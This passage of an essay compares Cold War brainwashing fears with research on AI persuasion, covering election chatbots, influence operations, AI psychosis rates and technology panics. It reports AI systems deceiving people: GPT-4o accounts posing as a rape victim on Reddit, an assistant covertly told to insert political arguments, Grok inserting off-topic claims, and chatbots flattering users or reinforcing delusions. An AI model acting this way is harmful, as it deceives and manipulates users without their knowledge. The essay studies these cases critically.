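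People seem to hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their views on most policies. In an experiment led by Hause Lin and published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbot moved the other side's voters by about two to four points, and some of the effect remained a month later. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but substantially bigger than he would expect from ordinary campaign ads.

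The researchers found a much larger effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which divided voters less along party lines. PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points after they talked to a chatbot that favoured the measure. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots were less than half as persuasive, which supports the explanation that they persuade by giving people information. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not rely on surprise.

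In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This was encouraging because it suggested that evidence presented patiently and in detail could persuade people with strange beliefs. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Costello and others found that AI could also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

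Earlier comparisons between AI and people were much less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness, though results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages from older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. A person with time to compose a message is at much less of a disadvantage than one typing replies under time pressure, so these results are compatible with later findings that AI was more persuasive than people in conversation.

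### No hidden psychological key

People who feared brainwashing imagined a secret technique that worked on the mind directly. An AI might have something similar if it could work out what a person privately believes and wants, and then choose the right words. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. The persuader had to get another player to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. Which facts would work depended on what the other player already knew and cared about.

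In the first version, the other player was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it was shown the program's knowledge and preferences. When it had to ask questions to learn them, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. When the researchers replaced the program with people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically clear only when it was shown what the other player knew and wanted. The model could evidently persuade people without being good at finding out what they knew and wanted. Newer models may be better at finding this out, which could make them more persuasive.

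Flattery does not seem to explain AI's persuasiveness either. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. The AI's ingratiation affected how people felt about the conversation but was not linked to whether they changed their minds. However, the AI was ingratiating with nearly everyone, so the researchers had few other people for comparison.

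No study has yet found a secret psychological technique for persuasion, and the experiments with slowed AI suggest that AI can beat a champion debater without one. Most of the experiments used short conversations with strangers, so we can learn little from them about influence that depends on months of trust.

When AI gains an advantage by making many claims quickly, people can't easily counter it by checking the facts, because nobody can look up 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. Whether those claims are true therefore depends largely on the companies that train the models and the people who write their instructions.

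## Does AI persuade as well outside the laboratory?

AI apparently does not yet persuade as well outside the laboratory, at least in politics. Researchers pay participants to stay and listen, but outside experiments most people never start a conversation with the AI. There are exceptions, though, and people's lack of interest protects them much less from an assistant they already use every day.

### Getting people to listen

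To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their views strongly, and that they tend to trust the AI. A door-to-door canvasser has neither advantage. The Chinese camps in Korea got around the attention problem by making lectures compulsory.

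Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how many people would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk to one. Their first campaign cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. In the second, they offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 102 wrote something and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least twice. Many of the others probably scrolled past without reading it, as people do with most advertisements.

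### The 2026 midterm elections

According to Tadepalli, American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterms and acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective.

Some campaigns also used chatbots that text voters and answer their replies, which is closer to what researchers have tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI". He used the chatbots anyway because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening, and he said the decision was probably the most complicated of his campaign.

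Few voters answered such messages. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded, and says that 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more. In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent.

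Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells AI texting, gives a higher figure in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He says 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. He has a commercial reason to quote high numbers, and his firm had only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from the two and a half million texts it had sent that year, though it may have texted many people more than once. Ten texts can take just a few minutes, so some of the longer conversations may have lasted much less than an hour.

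Tadepalli's most ambitious argument rests on the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of spending on AI advertisements, so if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls also miss by a few points for many reasons, and an error of four points could easily hide an AI effect of half a point in either direction. The advertisements were also a poor test of what AI does best, because they were videos rather than conversations.

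Some uses of AI may also still be secret. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly disdained data while relying heavily on digital advertising and on the firm Cambridge Analytica, which exploited voters' social media data. It warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until well after the vote.

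The results are evidence against the much stronger claim that whichever side buys the most AI will win. To detect a smaller effect, a campaign would have to randomly choose which voters its chatbot texts, then survey both those voters and the ones it didn't text.

### Influence operations

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for propaganda campaigns abroad. Tadepalli says that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, so none had reached a real audience of any size. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Governments that run such campaigns might have been expected to get more out of AI than an American candidate does, because they have plenty of money and few scruples.

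Tadepalli gives a similar example from American lobbying. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but he has no data on their effect.

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones, such as an operation that replies to itself, are probably easier to catch. Its first report also describes models that are now more than two years old. Still, the operations show that being able to write unlimited propaganda almost for free doesn't bring readers.

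### The Zurich experiment and fraud

The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory comes from an experiment that should not have taken place. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the AI's accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at doing so. OpenAI had placed the same model at only about the 78th percentile when it paid contractors to rate similar written arguments.

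The people on the forum had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with software. The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people will lie too. That is a fair point, but the deception also makes the result harder to interpret. A reader may concede to a supposed rape victim out of sympathy, or because it seems cruel to argue, so the ranking does not show how persuasive the AI's arguments would have been without a false identity. The AI also didn't have to compete for attention, which is the main obstacle for campaigns, because the forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds and read the replies. The experiment therefore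 fits Simon's view that AI persuades well once it has people's attention, and it shows that there are places outside the laboratory where people give it that attention.

Fraudsters can also get attention by pretending to be someone the victim has to listen to. According to Hong Kong police, in early 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of his chief financial officer and other colleagues, and paid out about $25 million. The fakes persuaded him by copying faces and voices he already trusted, which takes no skill in argument. We can't tell from one case how often such frauds succeed.

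### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated that winning one extra vote would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot ($75 in the published version) and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. These figures, which people often quote as a sign that AI is already the cheaper way to persuade voters, depend heavily on two assumptions.

In the researchers' experiments, a chatbot and a campaign video each raised support for a policy on college fees for immigrants by about 13 points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. To estimate a price from these results, the researchers had to guess how much of the effect would remain outside the laboratory.

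For the video, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in the experiment a real advertisement would have. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one vote for every 2,000 viewings. At five cents a viewing, each vote costs $100.

They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full five-point effect. Winning one vote would then take 20 conversations, each costing $2.39 through a paid survey website or up to $3.68 through the unpaid Meta advertisement.

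Using the experts' median lowers the video's cost to about $7 a vote. Applying the same 14 per cent to the chatbot raises its cost to between about $340 and $530 a vote. The chatbot probably deserves a smaller discount, because someone who types replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But the discount would have to be very different for the chatbot to cost less than the video.

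*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models, from 2025, were clearly more persuasive than campaign advertisements. They raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement on the same policy. If the extra effect lasted, it would cut the chatbot's cost by about a third, which is much less than the uncertainty about the discounts.

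AI persuasion is also hard to scale. The researchers calculated that showing their $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They thought even these figures might be too high, because people are more willing to respond to a university than to a campaign.

### An assistant people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested whether such a company could change its users' views. They built their own assistant, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government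 to everyone. They told it to add a sentence or two at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation turned to a related topic such as jobs or money.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in this group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all users a daily economics story and suggested financial topics to talk about. By the end of the eight weeks, 40 per cent of the group still had not seen basic income mentioned.

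The researchers also asked users whether they would support a payment of $1,500 a month, and treated the answers as votes. The eight weeks of hints moved this hypothetical vote by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. One open conversation with a different group at the end of the study moved it by 21 points.

The rarity of the arguments can't be the whole explanation, because users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings heard them more than twice as often as users whose habits gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were probably too short, at about 54 words in a typical conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. In an earlier test with similar instructions, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and the users' views moved considerably further.

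Even these small hints made users in the group slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but more of them would notice. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A determined company could train a model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, and its users might have trusted it for much longer than four weeks.

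Sometimes users raise politics themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. The voter already wanted to stop Pratt, but the advice may have decided her vote. Such requests seem to be rare. Velez and his colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

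Campaigns can try to influence these answers without the company's help. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that, in tests, chatbots answering questions about Georgia's Senate race kept returning to Jon Ossoff's campaign pages because the pages were detailed and clearly labelled.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts one million voters who do not yet support its candidate. If 1.7 per cent reply, it has 17,000 conversations. If 10 to 20 per cent of those conversations are long, that makes 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations.

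The next step is to estimate how often long conversations change votes. The *Nature* study of Harris and Trump supporters found shifts of about two to four points on a scale of support for a candidate, but a voter can move that far and still vote the same way. Chen and colleagues' five-point effect after a month fits better, because they counted people who came to support a policy. At that rate, the campaign gains 85 to 170 votes.

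This estimate assumes that people who reply to a text are as persuadable as paid volunteers, that choosing a candidate is like supporting a policy, and that people who leave early are unaffected. It also assumes that no one is so annoyed by the texts that they vote for the other side, and that the opponent has no chatbot. Most of these assumptions make the estimate too high. Using the 21-point effect that Velez and his colleagues measured immediately after an open conversation would raise the gain to between about 360 and 710 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so a gain of that size could matter, but very rarely.

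Suppose instead that the million voters consult an AI assistant every day, and the company running it wants the same candidate to win.

| Method | Voters reached | Assumed change in votes | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot sends texts | 1,700 to 3,400 in long conversations | 5 points | 85 to 170 |
| Assistant drops hints for eight weeks | About 600,000 at least once | 1 point, averaged over all million | 10,000 |
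| Assistant has one long political conversation with every user | 1,000,000 | 5 points | 50,000 |

The last row is close to the largest effect a single conversation could have, since most people who want help with something like a recipe won't sit through a political argument. The middle row is more realistic, but its one-point estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Opinions about a basic income are also probably easier to change than votes for a candidate.

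Even so, if the middle row is roughly right, the assistant gains about 60 to 120 times as many votes as the texts, despite having a much smaller effect on each person it reaches. According to CyberScoop, a Pew survey in June found that a quarter of American adults, around 65 million people, use chatbots daily. No single company has all of them, and rival assistants might lean in different directions. A company would also have trouble hiding an attempt to sway votes, because its assistant would be making its arguments to millions of people. Outsiders could ask it the same questions every week and see whether the answers had begun to favour one side.

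## Which Cold War errors could exaggerate the danger from AI?

Six errors that people made about brainwashing could also exaggerate the danger from AI. Two are already common: treating a brief shift in opinion as a lasting change of belief, and citing dramatic cases without saying how rare they are. The other four seem rarer in published research but are easy to make.

### Inferring a secret technique from a strange result

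People who saw Cardinal Mindszenty confess in a flat voice concluded that his jailers had some unknown method. They thought about how likely such a confession was with that method, but they also needed to ask how likely it was without it.

A confession is weak evidence of a secret technique if ordinary coercion produces confessions almost as often. Suppose an observer in 1949 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government has such a technique. A prisoner is 50 per cent likely to confess if it does, and 40 per cent likely to confess under ordinary coercion. Among 1,000 such governments with one prisoner each, 100 would have the technique, and 50 of their prisoners would confess. The other 900 would use ordinary coercion, and 360 of their prisoners would confess. Only 50 of the 410 confessions would come from the technique, so a confession should raise the observer's estimate from 10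 per cent to about 12 per cent.

He would reach 85 per cent if he thought ordinary coercion produced a confession only 1 per cent of the time. Many people in 1949 seem to have assumed something like this, because they did not know what months of isolation and lost sleep could do. Interrogators in Korea later got false confessions from nearly half of the American aviators they pressed, without any secret technique, so 40 per cent is a much better estimate than 1 per cent.

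The nearest AI parallel is the reaction to people who develop delusions while using chatbots. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, one of many such stories, explains that chatbots can respond to grandiose or paranoid ideas with encouragement. This is a more ordinary explanation than some new power over the mind, which a reader might infer from such stories. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the trouble arises when a vulnerable person spends a lot of time with a chatbot that flatters him and makes things up. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence on such delusions, points out that no reported case has established that AI caused one. The chatbot might have set off the illness, made it worse, or just supplied the content of the delusion.

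Researchers who study persuasion have mostly avoided this error. When AI models beat champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for an ordinary explanation and found one in the number of claims the AI made. After they controlled for that number, the AI's remaining lead was too small to distinguish from zero. They also checked whether the AI won by sounding more certain, as earlier work had suggested, and found that it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

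A result that is hard to get without a secret technique would be better evidence that one exists. If an AI wrote as slowly as a human debater and made no more claims, but still changed people's views twice as much, the possibility of an unknown method would deserve serious attention.

### Mistaking compliance for conversion

The captured airmen confessed to germ warfare but retracted their confessions as soon as they were free. It was a mistake to treat those confessions as evidence of changed beliefs, and a researcher makes a similar mistake by treating a signature, or a rating given a minute after a conversation with an AI, as proof of a new conviction.

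*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. The experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and to sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. In the second experiment, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

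The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI had mostly persuaded sympathisers to act rather than won over new supporters. The opinion changes came mainly from people who had not supported the cause before. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were also not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures.

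The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinions and signatures. The difference between supporters and non-supporters is stronger evidence that changing someone's mind is separate from getting them to act.

A campaign may not care whether people believe in its petition, since their signatures count either way. Hunter made the same point about prisoners who only acted as if they had changed their minds. An AI that gets sympathisers to act could give a campaign a political advantage, but it calls for different precautions from one that changes people's convictions.

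Even careful researchers sometimes use words that are too strong. The paper on expert persuaders describes the AI as more effective at "converting opponents", but most of the AI's effect had faded months later.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) similarly concludes that participants had "internalized the arguments rather than merely complying superficially". One chatbot argued for an ethics of duty and another for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences. Each group had about 60 people. The conclusion rests on a follow-up two weeks later, when both chatbots' effects were still visible, though the duty chatbot's had weakened.

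If people's answers are still changed after two weeks, that is reasonable evidence that they weren't just being polite, though they might also remember their earlier answers and want to be consistent. Two weeks is too short to show that a moral outlook has changed for good.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is more cautious. In conversations with a manipulative chatbot, people's ratings of their beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average. The paper acknowledges that it measured beliefs only immediately after the conversations, so it cannot distinguish lasting change from "transient compliance". The average also counts movement in either direction, so it is a poor measure of how far the chatbot moved people in the intended direction.

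Many studies still measure opinions only once after the conversation. Anyone who quotes their figures as the number of minds changed repeats the Cold War error of treating what people say at the time as a lasting change of mind. Researchers can check for lasting change by asking the same people again months later, preferably in a survey that does not remind them of the conversation.

### Citing dramatic cases without a base rate

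The 21 American prisoners who refused to go home alarmed the country, though more than 4,400 others had come back. In 2025 the newsletter The Honest Broker ran the headline "Tens of Thousands of AI Users Now Believe ChatGPT Is God". Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, reasonably replied by asking readers to look at the numbers. If 50,000 of 500 million users held that belief, they would be one in 10,000, and some might have believed something equally strange without a chatbot.

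Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This finding is worrying, and it may help companies improve their chatbots' replies. But the people in the study were already delusional, so it can't show what share of users become delusional, however many messages it covers.

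Three attempts to measure how common AI psychosis is give very different answers because they count different things. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimates how many people develop the condition each year. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described a chatbot making it worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

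| Estimate | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | New cases of AI psychosis in a year | 1 in 100,000 (strict definition) to 1 in 10,000 (loose) |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose notes, from December 2022 to April 2026, describe a chatbot worsening psychosis | 1 in 7,700 |
| OpenAI | Users whose messages in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania | 1 in 1,400 |

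Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but it is hard to see how, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week. The hospital figure probably misses many cases, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. But people who receive mental health care are also more likely than the general public to become psychotic.

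OpenAI's figure includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT, and some who aren't ill at all. The company itself warns about false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when a disease is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test that always detects it but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will flag about ten healthy people for every one who is ill.

Of the 28 patients in the hospital records, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. Reviewers judged that a chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. But 17 patients were having their first psychotic episode, so people at the start of an illness may be especially at risk.

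A low rate can still mean that many people suffer. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate, and 0.07 per cent of them is 560,000 people. To find out how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use it. Until someone does this, the evidence supports neither headlines about an epidemic nor a claim that chatbots are harmless.

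### Treating missing evidence as proof of concealment

Biderman's audiences suspected that he had missed the real technique, and Richard Helms was still warning about Soviet advances in 1964, after the CIA's own search had failed. Someone reasoning the same way today might say that companies must be secretly steering their users, and are so good at it that nobody can find any sign of it.

The suspicion has some basis. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recounts that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was so clumsy that it made the news, but a more careful attempt might have gone unreported.

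Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, but individual users are bad at noticing it. In the eight-week experiment, people rated how much their assistant was "trying to persuade" them on a five-point scale. Those with the covertly persuasive assistant gave ratings only 0.13 points higher than those with an ordinary one. The researchers could see this difference by comparing two large groups, but one user would have had little evidence of persuasion.

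Outside auditors can look for covert campaigns by tracking a chatbot's answers. If an audit would catch nine out of ten campaigns, a clean result is strong evidence that there isn't one, but it is weak evidence if the audit would catch only one in ten. An auditor using new accounts might miss a company that steered only voters in one state, or one that used what its assistant remembered about each person. These possible gaps are reasons to improve the audit, but they are not evidence that a campaign exists.

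Linch deals with missing evidence sensibly. He thinks experiments may understate how persuasive AI models can be, because researchers have practical and ethical reasons not to draw out their full ability. But he gives more weight to how little effect anyone can see in the world, so he lowers his estimate of current ability rather than concluding that AI is already having a large but hidden effect.

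Before the 2026 midterms, some commentators warned that the most important uses of AI might not become known until well after the vote. This was reasonable, since campaigns keep secrets. But if former staff talk, researchers study the results and little emerges, the warning should carry less weight over time. If people instead grow more suspicious the longer nothing emerges, no evidence could change their minds.

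### Building the weapon because a rival might have it

Helms and his colleagues argued that the Communists might be able to control minds, so the CIA had to learn how to do it too. Milder forms of this argument appear in work on AI.

Google's safety framework lets the company take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if anyone can get the same capabilities elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Companies could also be wrong about their rivals, as the CIA was about the Soviets and LSD.

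Researchers, too, sometimes build what they are worried about. To find out how persuasive AI could become, Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom work for the British government's AI Security Institute, used 56,283 conversations to train a model to pick the most persuasive reply. Their work was much easier to justify than the CIA's, because their participants had agreed to be in a study and they published results that regulators can use. But anyone who wants to build such a system can also read the paper.

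The secret experiment on Reddit by University of Zurich researchers was much closer to MKUltra. Linch calls it unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, and Helms defended drugging strangers on similar grounds. Both had a point, but the same argument could excuse almost any abuse of an experimental subject. Linch, unlike Helms, does not use it to justify the experiment.

The case for matching a rival is also weaker for persuasion than for many weapons. If a hostile government's chatbots were frightening British pensioners into withdrawing their savings, the ability to frighten pensioners abroad would not protect Britain. It would do better to warn people and help banks spot unusual withdrawals. A chatbot that answered the false claims might also help, but it would not need to be secret.

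If officials decide to build a persuasive system for defensive research, they should first write down what they need to learn and what result would make them stop. The CIA had no rule requiring this.

### Relying on people who gain from the claim

James Vicary was seeking a patent when he announced that invisible messages had sold popcorn. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made a similarly impressive claim about data. Its parent company's marketing material said it held "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." Many people believed that the firm could work out a voter's personality from Facebook and then choose the advertisement that would change that person's vote.

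Much of the data came from an app with a personality quiz, made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, who had not signed up. Facebook estimated that this could have affected as many as 87 million people. Kogan's company then sold data on about 30 million American voters, or predictions based on that data, to Cambridge Analytica's parent company.

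Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating in 2017 and reviewed 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) wrote that Cambridge Analytica's claim to hold 5,000 data points on each person might have been an exaggeration. The amount of data varied greatly from person to person, and the personality inventories in one list of the firm's data sets held only ten data points for each of 30 million people.

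The ICO also found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and free software that any data analyst could download. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had gone into building them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some of the staff doubted the predictions and were uneasy about what their bosses were telling the public. Simon notes that personalised persuasion has been a recurrent worry since Cambridge Analytica, but in later experiments with AI, tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each person made them little more persuasive.

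The abuse of personal data was real, however. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and a court fined the firm's parent company £18,000 for disobeying an ICO order. Alexander Nix, who had run the firm, was banned from acting as a company director for seven years. The ICO also found that the firm had planned to move its data abroad to escape regulators.

The ICO investigated the use of data and did not measure whether anyone's vote had changed. It could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, had been used in a particular part of a campaign. So the letter undermines the firm's boasts but does not prove that the firm's advertisements had no effect.

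The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries and a limited analysis of party membership data. According to Byline Times (2020), supporters of Brexit presented this finding as if there had been no wrongdoing, though the ICO's letter was limited in scope.

Cambridge Analytica's opponents also had a reason to believe its sales pitch, because it explained how they had lost. Claims about persuasion are particularly prone to exaggeration that benefits both a company and its critics, which leaves neither with much reason to check them.

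The same conflict of interest exists with AI. A firm that sells AI texting to campaigns has a reason to quote high response rates. An AI company may look more impressive to investors if its models seem irresistible, though it also risks attracting regulation. OpenAI benefits from a low estimate of how many of its users are psychotic. Their claims may be true, but outsiders should check them before anyone relies on them.

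Independent researchers also benefit from alarming results, which attract attention and money. But those who compared AI with expert persuaders published a follow-up that made their own headline finding less dramatic, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more.

### Is it just another technology panic?

The psychologist Amy Orben argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that societies keep having much the same panic about new technology. She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared the habit to alcoholism. Later experts worried in similar terms about comic books, television, video games and social media.

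Orben describes a cycle with four stages. First, the public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by responding, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they start again with basic questions that earlier researchers asked about the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

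Politicians can benefit from public fear. In 1954 Senator Estes Kefauver won attention by investigating comics such as *Superman*, and he later ran for president. Blaming comics for juvenile crime was also easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. Scientists benefit too, because a worried public will pay for research.

Orben also identifies an argument that keeps panics going, which is that a technology's true effects will take more time to appear. This argument is hard to refute because someone can always ask researchers to wait longer. People who expect AI to change politics slowly should therefore say what they expect to see, and by when.

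Some AI persuasion research fits the cycle, since a study of one model can be out of date within months. But researchers have drawn on some earlier work. The report on the eight-week experiment cites a 1959 paper and notes that persuasion experiments have long found larger effects than appear in the real world.

Orben's history is also a weak guide to whether a particular fear is justified. It mostly concerns children's leisure, whereas much of the worry about AI is about adults, elections and fraud. A list of past panics includes the fear of radio because that fear now seems silly, but it leaves out warnings that turned out to be right. To estimate the base rate of mistaken fears, someone would have to count both kinds of warning.

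Calling a fear a panic can therefore be a way of dismissing it without looking at the evidence. Orben herself warned about this in a 2025 article in *Science*, in which she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued that technology companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation. According to the University of Cambridge, they also said that companies obstruct access to the data that independent researchers need. Matias compared this with how oil and chemical companies had exploited slow science. He added that it does no good to tell people to distrust their own experience for lack of evidence "when that evidence is not being compiled".

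Exaggeration does harm too. In Perspectives Daily, the historian Jennifer Miller describes how democracies that feared Communist propaganda in the 1940s and early 1950s censored publications and investigated people's loyalty. West Germany banned its Communist party in 1956. Governments that overestimate how persuasive AI is might similarly restrict what people can read or say, on the grounds that this protects them from manipulation.

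Orben and Matias propose a way to act before the evidence is complete. Policymakers would agree in advance how much evidence of harm they need to start testing a remedy, and would need less if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. For example, a government could try independent audits of one popular chatbot's political answers before anyone had proved that the chatbot was swaying votes. If the audits found nothing after a year, the government could scale them back, and the company would have gained nothing by withholding its data.

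## Could the comparison make us underestimate the danger?

Yes, it could. People misjudged brainwashing, but we can't infer from that how persuasive AI is or will become. The few Cold War prisoners whose beliefs really changed had mostly spent months or years hearing one side. That finding should make us more worried about AI, and researchers have only begun to study how months of talking with an AI affect people.

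### The argument from history

The reassuring argument runs as follows:

1. People in the 1950s greatly overestimated brainwashing.
2. AI persuasion resembles brainwashing.
3. So people are probably overestimating AI persuasion too.

The first premise is true of conversion but not of compliance. In looking for a secret technique, people underestimated the ordinary ones.

The second premise mistakes a similarity between two fears for a similarity between the things feared. Both fears concern an influence that its victims can't notice. But the fear of brainwashing turned out to be exaggerated because the captors had no new technique, much of their teaching was bad propaganda, and the prisoners went home to a country where almost nobody agreed with it. The history is reassuring only if AI persuasion has similar weaknesses. As far as anyone knows, AI has no secret technique either, but it argues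 much better than the camp lecturers did, and its users' exposure doesn't end as the prisoners' did when they went home.

The comparison with the brainwashing panic also starts from a fear we already know was exaggerated. In the 1950s, doctors warned that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies replied that nobody had proved it. Someone who compared AI with cigarettes would conclude that we should listen to early warnings. Neither comparison is much use for predicting the danger of AI, because whoever chooses it already knows whether the earlier warnings were right.

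### Five differences

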